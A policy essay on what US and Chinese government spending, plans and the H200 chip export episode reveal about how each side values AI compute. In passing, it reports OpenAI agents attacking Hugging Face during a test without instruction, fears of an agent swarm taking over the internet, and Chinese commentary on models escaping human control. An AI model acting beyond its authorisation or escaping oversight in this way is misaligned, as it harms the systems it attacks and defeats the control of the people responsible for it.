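The companies are spending $670 billion of their investors' money in the hope of profit. They have no reason to count the benefit to the country of staying ahead of China, except where a customer pays for it. Their spending is therefore decent evidence about M, the ordinary economic value of compute, and perhaps about what their executives believe, but it is almost no evidence about V, the value a government places on winning.

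Low public spending also doesn't prove that a government places little value on compute. Suppose officials think that 100,000 more chips in American data centres would be worth $50 billion to the nation. If companies are about to buy those chips anyway, the government doesn't need to spend anything. It would have to pay only for chips that companies didn't want, and there have been few of those.

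The size of the American lead makes it even harder to infer what Washington believes about the race from what it spends. Suppose the contest formula applies again, with a $10 trillion prize, a race certain to have one winner, and 5 million American chips against a rival's 1 million. At r = 1, another 100,000 chips are worth about $27 billion to the leader, more than five times the $5 billion they would cost at $50,000 each. At r = 4, they are worth only $1.2 billion, because the leader is already almost sure to win. A government that spends nothing on extra chips may think there is no race, or it may think the race is very decisive and its companies have practically won it.

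Washington also can't count AI companies' chips as its own. Segal describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk while the company's model was still supporting American operations in Iran. The government could punish a supplier, but it had not been able to get the terms it wanted. In a war it would have stronger legal powers to direct production, so private compute has some strategic value to the state, though less than the same compute under its own control.

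Companies also help produce the official rhetoric. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement the day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Addressed to the president, it said "America Must Win the AI War" and linked to a plan for doing so. A company that sells to the government gains if officials believe this, whether or not it is true, which is a reason to look for evidence in what the government spends.

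Evidence of how much Washington values a lead in AI might include tax breaks for data centres, support for unpopular power lines, or bans on export sales. A ban on selling chips to China is stronger evidence than a speech because it costs American companies revenue.

### An exercise with a $200 billion rival

Published budgets cannot show what officials would do if they suddenly thought a rival was about to build AGI. RAND studied this question in its Two Moonshots exercise, cited earlier as evidence that beliefs affect policy. The exercise simulated a meeting of the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that considers national security decisions before they reach the president. Predd and colleagues report on six runs, each led by someone playing the National Security Advisor. Participants discussed options their staffs had prepared and recommended a course of action.

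In the first turn, participants received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had approved a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. That is about sixty times what Washington spent on civilian AI research in 2025. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that it had crossed a performance threshold it claimed was AGI, and asked for direct government support.

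China did not cross the threshold first in the scenario, but participants debated how American security would suffer if it had. Many of their disagreements were about facts they couldn't check, such as whether China's timetable was plausible and whether the American company's claim was true. They wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether AGI gave a durable first-mover advantage. In the formula's terms, they were being asked to spend on a race without knowing q or V.

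Participants' beliefs about first-mover advantage affected how seriously they took options that would speed up American AI at the risk of a crisis with China. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity favoured countering China's progress or accelerating their own country's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

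The exercise can't show whether the first-mover argument led people to want a tougher policy towards China or whether people who already wanted one found the argument more convincing. But people given the same intelligence reports still disagreed widely about what to do, so a designer who knew only what an attacking state's spies had learned would have trouble predicting its attack budget.

### Keeping a lead while slowing down

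In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that companies should improve their models more slowly but the United States should stay ahead of China. He called for a slower pace because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test without being told to. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm might take over much of the internet.

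His plan has three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, which Anthropic promised to allow immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

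Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only by the amount of their lead, because otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger" and says it could let China dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

The small American lead makes it difficult to slow down for safety work. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for this work would greatly reduce the danger. But Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, estimates that American models were "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones. If the lead is eight months and the United States slows down by eight months while China carries on, the two countries will be level. The same paper warns that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to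 cut corners on safety. To get a full year without falling behind, the United States would need a longer lead or a Chinese slowdown.

This is one reason Anthropic wants tighter controls on China's access to compute. It thinks these controls could help secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. On this view, a lead is valuable even to a government that doesn't want to dominate anyone, because it gives the government time to slow down and work on safety. To use invented numbers, suppose an extra month of safety work lowers the chance of a $50 trillion catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. A month of lead would then be worth $100 billion to a government that planned to use it for safety. Slowing down does not necessarily make compute less valuable, but a government can't use the same month both to work on safety and to stay ahead.

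Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, accepts that the United States can't stop developing AI while China continues. He objects that Amodei never says which field the lead is in, how large it must be or how it becomes military domination. China might lead in robotics and factories while the United States leads in software. Drones need minerals, energy and trained units as well as a good model. Bauschard also finds it inconsistent to warn that AI may escape human control but assume, when discussing China, that AI will obey whichever government builds it.

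Anthropic answers part of this in its May paper. It divides the competition into model intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and political resilience, and says that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Its example of a concrete gap is its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without help. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure. This is a plausible military advantage from a lead in models alone, and it is hard to reconcile with the normal technology view. The case for domination through drones is much weaker, for the reasons Bauschard gives.

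He adds that a large American lead might make Beijing think it is running out of time to act, and cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that China might then move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects. If so, chips that extend the lead also make war more likely.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, because controls that hold back Chinese laboratories hold back its competitors. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed rules for everyone. That is a reason to examine the argument closely, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

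Amodei went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, and set speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own development completely. He still opposes a pause and wants Washington to maintain export controls while it negotiates with China. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

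### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

By then Washington had begun to talk to Beijing about AI safety. Before the September 2026 summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, urged the two countries to discuss loss of control and ways to moderate the speed of development. The governments agreed to more modest steps, a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for telling each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' names for the dialogue. The White House named it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, while the Chinese government's announcement called it the AI Dialogue.

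CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. Berkowitz noted that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. Less than a week after Xi went home, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

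Bessent was more positive in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The aim was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings while the countries kept competing, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, according to the same report, Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

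The main public result came from the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, where they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This commitment would not limit how much compute either country could build. Neither side had explained how it would work by 28 November, when Udinmwen (2026) described the agreement in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

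The incident channel might even make winning slightly more attractive. In the earlier example, a 10% chance that taking the lead would cause a war reduced the value of winning to $5.2 trillion. If better communication halved that chance, winning would be worth $6.6 trillion, and each extra chip would be worth about a quarter more. The channel can prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding, but it is less likely to stop a rival that understands the situation and attacks to prevent the leader from winning.

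The talks would lower the value of compute only if they convinced each side that the other was holding back, and there was little sign of that in November. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent said afterwards that the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition".

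## What Beijing says about AI and what it funds

China is the state most likely to attack governed chips, because it is the main target of American export controls and its AI companies are the closest rivals to the American ones. Its published plans are mostly about getting factories, hospitals and government offices to use AI, which on its own suggests a q near zero. But several leading Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI, and state investors recently put money into one of them. In November 2026 the Communist Party's main theoretical journal also warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

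### Plans for adoption

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. It aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and measured that goal by industrial output, with targets of more than 1 trillion yuan for the core AI industry and more than 10 trillion for related industries.

The State Council's AI Plus policy of August 2025 aims for adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar products to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that a country gains from AI mainly by using it, but they would doubt the five-year timetable because they expect this change to take decades.

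The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, continues the policy. Yang Jianlei's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("What We Need More as AI Grows Stronger"), published in the party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, quotes the plan's call to extend AI Plus and use China's plentiful data, complete industrial base and wide range of applications. Yang describes AI as a new tool of production with no consciousness or judgment of its own, and warns that mystical ideas about it could lead to strategic mistakes. Yang also admits that China still depends on foreign chips for high-end training, and hopes the shortage will push the country away from the Western habit of piling up compute and electricity.

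In April 2025, Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that China should rely on itself in AI, concentrate on overcoming obstacles such as high-end chips and basic software, and emphasise applications.

Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. According to Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, they and most of the industry are competing instead to get more out of limited compute, to spread AI through the economy and around the world, and to put it into robots, cars and other machines. Chan thinks they chose these goals partly because they lack chips and capital. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, whereas four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

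The strongest evidence for Chan's reading may be that Chinese companies give their models away. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. (Luong works for the same congressional commission that called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024.) A government that expected the best model to give its owner power over everyone else would be unlikely to let companies publish theirs. But a country that is behind loses less by publishing than a leader would, so China might end this policy if it took the lead. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a July 2026 Reuters report that regulators were already considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

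### Companies and state laboratories that want AGI

Company leaders have different aims from the planners. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, repeatedly told investors in May 2026 that he was pursuing AGI. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, regards AI that improves its own development as a critical path to AGI. This view is the first premise of the dominance argument. Tang also sees risks to human oversight in such AI.

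Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, believes Beijing's statements about AI more than most observers do. He told the journalist Derek Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers that can let American companies solve the hard safety and security problems first. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) collects a dozen such interviews and finds that experts have become less certain that China isn't trying to build AGI.

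Some state-backed scientists want AGI too. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, proposed in 2023 that China give AGI the status it once gave to "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that produced its nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. In April of that year, the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng* in a long statement on the economy, but did not define the phrase. It is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task.

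Wanting AGI is also different from expecting a decisive advantage. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, jacquesthibs (2026) suggests that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Someone with those beliefs would expect very useful machines and large profits for their makers, but would not expect one country to be able to disarm the rest.

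Chinese researchers may also expect a slower route to AGI. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that they tend to imagine AGI coming through robots and experience of the physical world, while Americans imagine a sudden explosion in software. If Beijing's advisers agree, they would see compute as one of several inputs. In the contest formula, they would assume a low r, which would give even a state far behind in chips a reasonable chance of winning.

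### The *Qiushi* essay

Qing Yuan (2026) wrote in *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), appeared in the issue of 16 November 2026. The essay also says that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

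According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The warning takes up only one sentence of a long essay, but it was deliberate. Eleven days later, the journal's website repeated it in *Qiushi*'s *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter version of the essay.

Officials had been moving in this direction for some months. Xi said in Shanghai in July that AI must always remain under human control. A week later, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* ("Who Will Take the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?"), a commentary by Zhong Yan (2026) on *Qiushi*'s website, said that something people had long feared had finally happened. It explained Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because making them is its only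 goal, and it blamed the incident partly on America's preference for leaving AI to the market.

None of these writers proposes slowing down. Zhong rejects refusing to develop AI, and Qing Yuan wants governments to leave room for experiments while drawing red lines around safety. Qing suggests that countries begin by cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as disaster relief and public health, and complains that "individual countries" use export controls to split the AI supply chain.

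The essay matters for the value of compute because Qing accepts that an intelligence explosion is possible. Qing concludes that the danger crosses borders and no country can manage it alone, though others could conclude from the same premise that the first country to have one will dominate the rest. In the race models, Qing's conclusion raises C, the cost of a catastrophe, and leaves V, the value of winning, unchanged. A government that shared this view would have more reason to accept mutual restraint, if it believed its rival would keep to it.

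### What the state pays for

Chinese state spending on chips and AI is large, but most of the published amounts are for industry. The table lists the main amounts, converted at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

| Money | Date | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| National chip fund, three phases | 2014, 2019 and 2024 | 687 billion yuan ($103 billion) | Chip factories, equipment and design |
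| National computing hubs, direct investment | 2022 to mid-2024 | 43.5 billion yuan ($6.5 billion) | Data centres, mainly for general use |
| National AI industry fund | 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($9 billion) | Shares in AI companies |
| State investors in DeepSeek | June and October 2026 | About 30 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) | Shares in a frontier developer |

The rows overlap, since the chip fund's third phase backs the AI fund, which has invested in DeepSeek. They also leave a lot out. Bank of America estimated in 2025 that Chinese governments would provide as much as 400 billion yuan of that year's capital spending on AI. Nobody has published how much of that went to training frontier models.

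The chip fund is the clearest sign that Beijing has wanted a self-sufficient chip industry for over a decade. The fund's third phase alone, set up in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan. Chan calls the effort "Manhattan Project-like", and the five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to get past export controls. Nvidia supplied at least 90% of China's AI chips before 2023, but Chinese firms supplied nearly 41% in 2025. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026. These chips still perform well below Nvidia's best because Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines.

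Spending on chip factories fits either view of AI, because a country that can't buy the best chips would build its own whether it wanted them for hospitals or for superintelligence. This spending also affects the budget for attacking governed chips. Breaking a governed chip yields compute now but leaves the country dependent on the next foreign shipment, so a government whose main aim is self-reliance would rather spend the money on a domestic substitute. Beijing has at times discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's chips at all.

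DeepSeek is the best public example of state money going into frontier training. Its first outside funding round, in June 2026, raised more than 50 billion yuan and valued it at over $50 billion, according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). State investors contributed about 2%. In October the company raised another 105.5 billion yuan, about 27% of it from state investors, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, as relayed by Zhidongxi's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). DeepSeek doubled the size of this round partway through, partly because the price of Nvidia's high-end chips kept rising. Company records confirm that the state-owned operators China Mobile and China Telecom were among the investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*.

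If DeepSeek spent all $4.4 billion of the state's money on chips at $50,000 each, it could buy about 88,000. That would make a large cluster, but the sum is less than 1% of what the largest American technology companies were expected to spend on clusters in 2026. The chip fund has raised more than twenty times DeepSeek's $4.4 billion.

The investors also got shares, so their investment is only weak evidence about V. The national AI fund put 1 billion yuan into the first round and received about 0.28% of the company, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (2026). That price values DeepSeek at about 357 billion yuan ($53 billion), close to the reported valuation, so the fund seems to have paid roughly the same price as private investors. A government that put a high strategic value on DeepSeek's success might have paid more, or given the company money without asking for shares.

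The jump from 2% to 27% in four months could mean that Beijing had begun to see DeepSeek as a strategic asset, or that state firms wanted part of a fashionable investment. Officials have not clarified which. At a press conference on 19 October, a director at the industry ministry said the national AI fund had invested in a number of good projects but did not name them or give amounts, as Zhantou Guancha's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) noted.

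### Would Beijing expect to lose its power?

China could pay far more for chips than their commercial value, even with no hope of winning anything, if its leaders feared what an American victory would do to them. Delaney's IAPS essay *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines this fear as a premise of *Superintelligence Strategy*, that China will expect "near-total" disempowerment if the United States develops superintelligence and nobody else has anything similar. By this Delaney means that the Communist Party falls from power or that China stops being a great power.

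The main argument for the premise is the dominance doctrine. Delaney adds that Beijing would probably recognize the danger in advance. American laboratories are unlikely to keep their secrets, so Chinese intelligence is likely to follow American progress closely. If the takeoff lasted months or years, Beijing would have time to notice it.

Delaney's other reason is that an American superintelligence might escape control and disempower both countries. That would be as bad for Beijing as an American victory, but the risk gives Beijing little reason to buy chips, because more Chinese compute would not make an American system safer and might even increase the danger by hurrying the Americans. A government worried mainly about this danger would do better to spend its money on negotiation or sabotage.

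Delaney's argument against the premise is much the same as Fearon's, that a nuclear deterrent is very hard to neutralise. Even an attack that disabled most of China's missiles might leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. Sheehan told Thompson that nuclear security specialists find it very hard to accept that superintelligence would give a country a decisive advantage. Chinese generals presumably have specialists who would tell them the same.

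Beijing might also fail to see the danger even if it were real. Delaney thinks influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Spies could report exactly what an American laboratory had built but be unable to predict how it would change the balance of power. Chorzempa says Chinese companies expect to catch up within months, and a government that shared this expectation would see no reason to panic. Delaney responds that China might lack the compute to compete even if it had the same models, and that possibility is a reason for China to want more chips.

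Delaney puts the chance that the premise holds at about 70%, mainly because Chinese leaders should become much better informed as AI advances. This is a forecast, and the evidence for what they believed in late 2026 is weaker. Xi, Yang, Zhong and Qing all discuss AI's importance or its dangers, but none of them says that an American superintelligence would end Chinese sovereignty. The clearest Chinese statement of a similar fear comes from Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. According to *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), he wrote in September that he had no choice but to join "the cruel arms race" and that he didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He worried that a company would hoard the technology, and his remedy was to make AI cheap and open.

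A change in this one belief could greatly change what China would pay. In an example with invented numbers, a batch of chips would lower the chance of American domination by 1 percentage point if the belief were true, and do nothing if it were false. If Beijing would give up $10 trillion to avoid domination, the batch is worth $100 billion in the first case. Leaders who thought there was a 2% chance of the first case would pay $2 billion on top of the chips' commercial value. At 40%, they would pay $40 billion. The increase comes entirely from a change of opinion in Beijing, without any new weapon or better chip.

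Even leaders who expected disempowerment might not spend the money on chips. Delaney thinks that if China expected disempowerment, there would be a 60% chance that it would attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Combined with the 70% chance that China expects disempowerment, this gives the whole sequence a probability of about 25%. Cyberattacks on data centres would compete with attacks on governed chips for the same money and some of the same experts.

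### How quickly Beijing could change its mind

China has reversed its priorities quickly before. Chan says the American export controls of 2022 and 2023 shocked the party and government and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority across the whole supply chain. Those controls did visible harm, whereas the danger from superintelligence is still a prediction. A successful American cyberattack that relied on a new model, or a sudden jump in capabilities, could make that danger just as visible.

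In 2024, Aschenbrenner expected such a change. His Situational Awareness predicts that once the Communist Party "wakes up to AGI", it will have a clear path to competing with the United States. Delaney points out that strategic ideas can go from absurd to orthodox within a generation, as mutual assured destruction did after the 1930s.

The people who might persuade the leadership already have access to it. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that scientists and other thinkers help shape Chinese policy, which does not all come from Xi. In January 2026 the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the World Is Paying Attention to Superintelligence"), a conversation between Peng Fei, one of its commentators, and Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A contributor to *China's Mythos Moment* worries that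 everyone with the expertise to brief the government also has a stake in the AI race. Like their counterparts in Washington, these advisers may gain if officials believe AI will decide everything.

When the United States restricts chip exports and talks of winning, Chinese officials may infer that Washington has evidence of AI's strategic importance. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compared how the two countries discussed DeepSeek's R1 model. Both sides pointed to its Nvidia chips, American officials as proof that the export controls leaked and Chinese state media as proof that they had failed. Liu and Widder argue that talk of a race justifies spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. If they are right, each government's q depends partly on what the other says.

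### What published texts leave out

A sentence in a party journal is weak evidence of a decision. Some readers think the *Qiushi* warning was the journal's own view, not a change of policy, according to jacquesthibs, and some read the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Party publications also disagree. Five months before the essay, Yang had dismissed fears that machines would replace people as a fog that needed clearing. Because the authors and journals differ, the disagreement looks more like an open debate than a change of mind.

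In July Xi said that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation, not one country's solo, according to Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026). Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's editor, suspects that the speech was partly meant to soothe foreigners. He compares it with Xi's defence of open trade at Davos in 2017, after which Beijing used economic pressure against several of its neighbours.

If China did decide to race, its leaders would have good reasons not to announce it, since that would invite tighter export controls and perhaps sabotage. They could keep publishing accurate plans for AI in hospitals and factories. China has run strategic projects in secret before. *China's Mythos Moment* notes that the government kept "Two Bombs, One Satellite" highly classified in its early years, and that Mao had whole cities built in the remote west to hide defence industries.

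A secret Chinese AI project would find it easier to hide its computing power than its researchers. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show which chips are inside or how busy they are, and nobody has a reliable estimate of China's total compute. The researchers would be harder to hide because China has few top AI researchers, and many of them have worked abroad. ChinaTalk's staff gave estimates ranging from 10% to 45% for the chance that Beijing would restrict China's first model with hacking abilities like Claude Mythos's to the government and the laboratories.

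Public budgets are therefore least informative about secret projects, the buyers that should worry chip designers most. A secret project could not easily place large orders with Nvidia or rent a foreign data centre without attracting attention, so it would have fewer alternatives than an ordinary Chinese company and more reason to unlock chips already in the country.

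## The H200 chip: what two governments' decisions reveal

The H200 is an Nvidia AI chip one generation older than Blackwell, the line that American companies were buying in 2026. That year the American government allowed Chinese companies to buy the H200, but the Chinese government mostly stopped them. Each government gave something up, so these decisions are better evidence of how much they value compute than speeches or published plans. The American government probably would not have allowed the sales in return for a 25% charge if it were certain that compute decides the AI race. China's willingness to leave hundreds of thousands of chips in storage suggests that it put a limit on what compute was worth.

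### The H20 and the suspicion of hidden controls

The United States began restricting exports of the best AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Each time, Nvidia designed a slower chip for the Chinese market to comply with the limits. It made the H20 after the second round.

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 too, which stopped sales, but it reversed the decision in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 had back doors. The regulator cited American legislators who wanted tracking features in exported chips, and American experts who had said the technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any such features, and the regulator published no evidence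 that they did. In August Washington agreed to license H20 sales in return for 15% of the revenue, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying, and sales stayed small.

No one has shown that the H20 was a governed chip, but Chinese officials suspected that it was. In public, at least, they responded by questioning the seller and steering their companies towards other chips, which they could do without defeating any controls.

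### Washington's offer

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China in exchange for a 25% fee, according to the legal news site JD Supra. The US government collects the fee as a tariff when Nvidia brings the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, into the United States on their way to China. The chips probably take this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that the tariff covers a narrow set of chips not intended for use in the United States.

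In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. An exporter must certify that the sale won't delay any American order and that China will receive no more than half as many of the chips as American customers have. The buyer must keep unauthorised users from renting the chips. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows.

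By May, Washington had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

### Beijing's permits

Few H200s were shipped to China at first. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told a House committee that the quantity shipped was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). The obstacle was China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, which had to approve each purchase.

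That month Chinese officials told several companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for running finished models. In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. Regulators told buyers they could use the rest of the chips allowed by the United States in Hong Kong, which lacks the data centres and spare power for many of them.

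About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people who spoke to Reuters (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, 2026). American export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so any chip there legally has already passed them. The chips needed only Beijing's approval to go to data centres on the mainland.

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued the rule on rented chips mentioned earlier. The next day Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but was no longer shipping any. She didn't say why or whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

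At $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys about 80,000 chips, so either most of the Hong Kong stockpile was still unsold or the estimate of 600,000 is too high. The 25% charge on the $2.4 billion in sales would have raised about $600 million for the American government. That is very little compared with the country's spending on computing clusters, which reaches the same amount in about eight hours.

### What the offer implies about Washington

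If Chinese companies had used their full allowances, they would have bought about a million H200s. The contest formula gives a rough idea of what that would have cost a government that believed in the race. Suppose, as before, that the United States has 5 million chips, its rival has 1 million, and the prize is worth $10 trillion. Suppose also that an H200 is as good as the chips they already have. If the race is certain to have one winner, a million more chips for the rival would have these effects:

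| | r = 1 | r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| American chance of winning before the sale | 83.3% | 99.8% |
| American chance of winning after the sale | 71.4% | 97.5% |
| Strategic loss to the United States | $1.19 trillion | $234 billion |

The sale would bring in $30 billion, plus $7.5 billion from the charge. Counting all $37.5 billion as a gain to the country overstates the benefit, because it ignores what the chips cost to make. Even then, the deal would be worth the strategic loss only to a government that put q below about 3% at r = 1, or below about 16% at r = 4, so an official who shared Aschenbrenner's expectations would have refused it.

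Supporters of the sale also argued that it would keep China dependent on American technology. Kessler said it would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had argued for years that giving up the Chinese market would be a disservice to the United States. If Chinese companies bought every H200 in place of a Huawei chip, the sale would add little to China's compute and might slow the growth of its chip industry. But they were so short of compute that they would probably have bought both.

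Washington may also have thought it was giving up little by allowing sales, because it expected Beijing to block most of them. By January Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to a note in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026).

The conditions in the January rule suggest that officials gave some weight to the race. The conditions put American customers first, and Blackwell chips remained off limits. One stated aim was to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. That is a low standard for anyone who expects a single winner, because in the contest formula a state with slightly more compute than its rival has only a slightly better than even chance of winning.

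The November rule is much stricter. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, that they know will supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that advanced models could help with weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It exempts the recommender systems that online shops and social media companies use. Washington was trying to let Chinese companies have compute for ordinary commerce but not for frontier models, or, in the formula's terms, to sell M without selling Δp.

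The two rules may reflect different officials' beliefs more than a change in the government's beliefs. The Commerce Department issued the November rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) cites a CNN report that Bessent had challenged the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in the White House Situation Room earlier that month. A single q for "Washington" averages over officials who disagree, and control of chip policy can pass between them within a year.

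### What restricted chips cost in China

While the stockpile sat in Hong Kong, buyers on the mainland were paying high prices for the same chip. The Reuters report on the stockpile gives one market source's prices for whole servers. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) adds the published result of a university's purchase of two H200 cards. Dollar amounts again use a rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

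| Item | Date | Price in yuan | Price in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server with eight H200s, quoted | October 2025 | about 2 million | $300,000, or $37,000 per chip |
| Server with eight H200s, quoted | End of October 2026 | over 6 million | $900,000, or $112,000 per chip |
| Single H200, bought by a university | 21 October 2026 | 437,350 | $65,000 |
| Server with Blackwell chips, quoted | End of October 2026 | over 20 million | $3 million |

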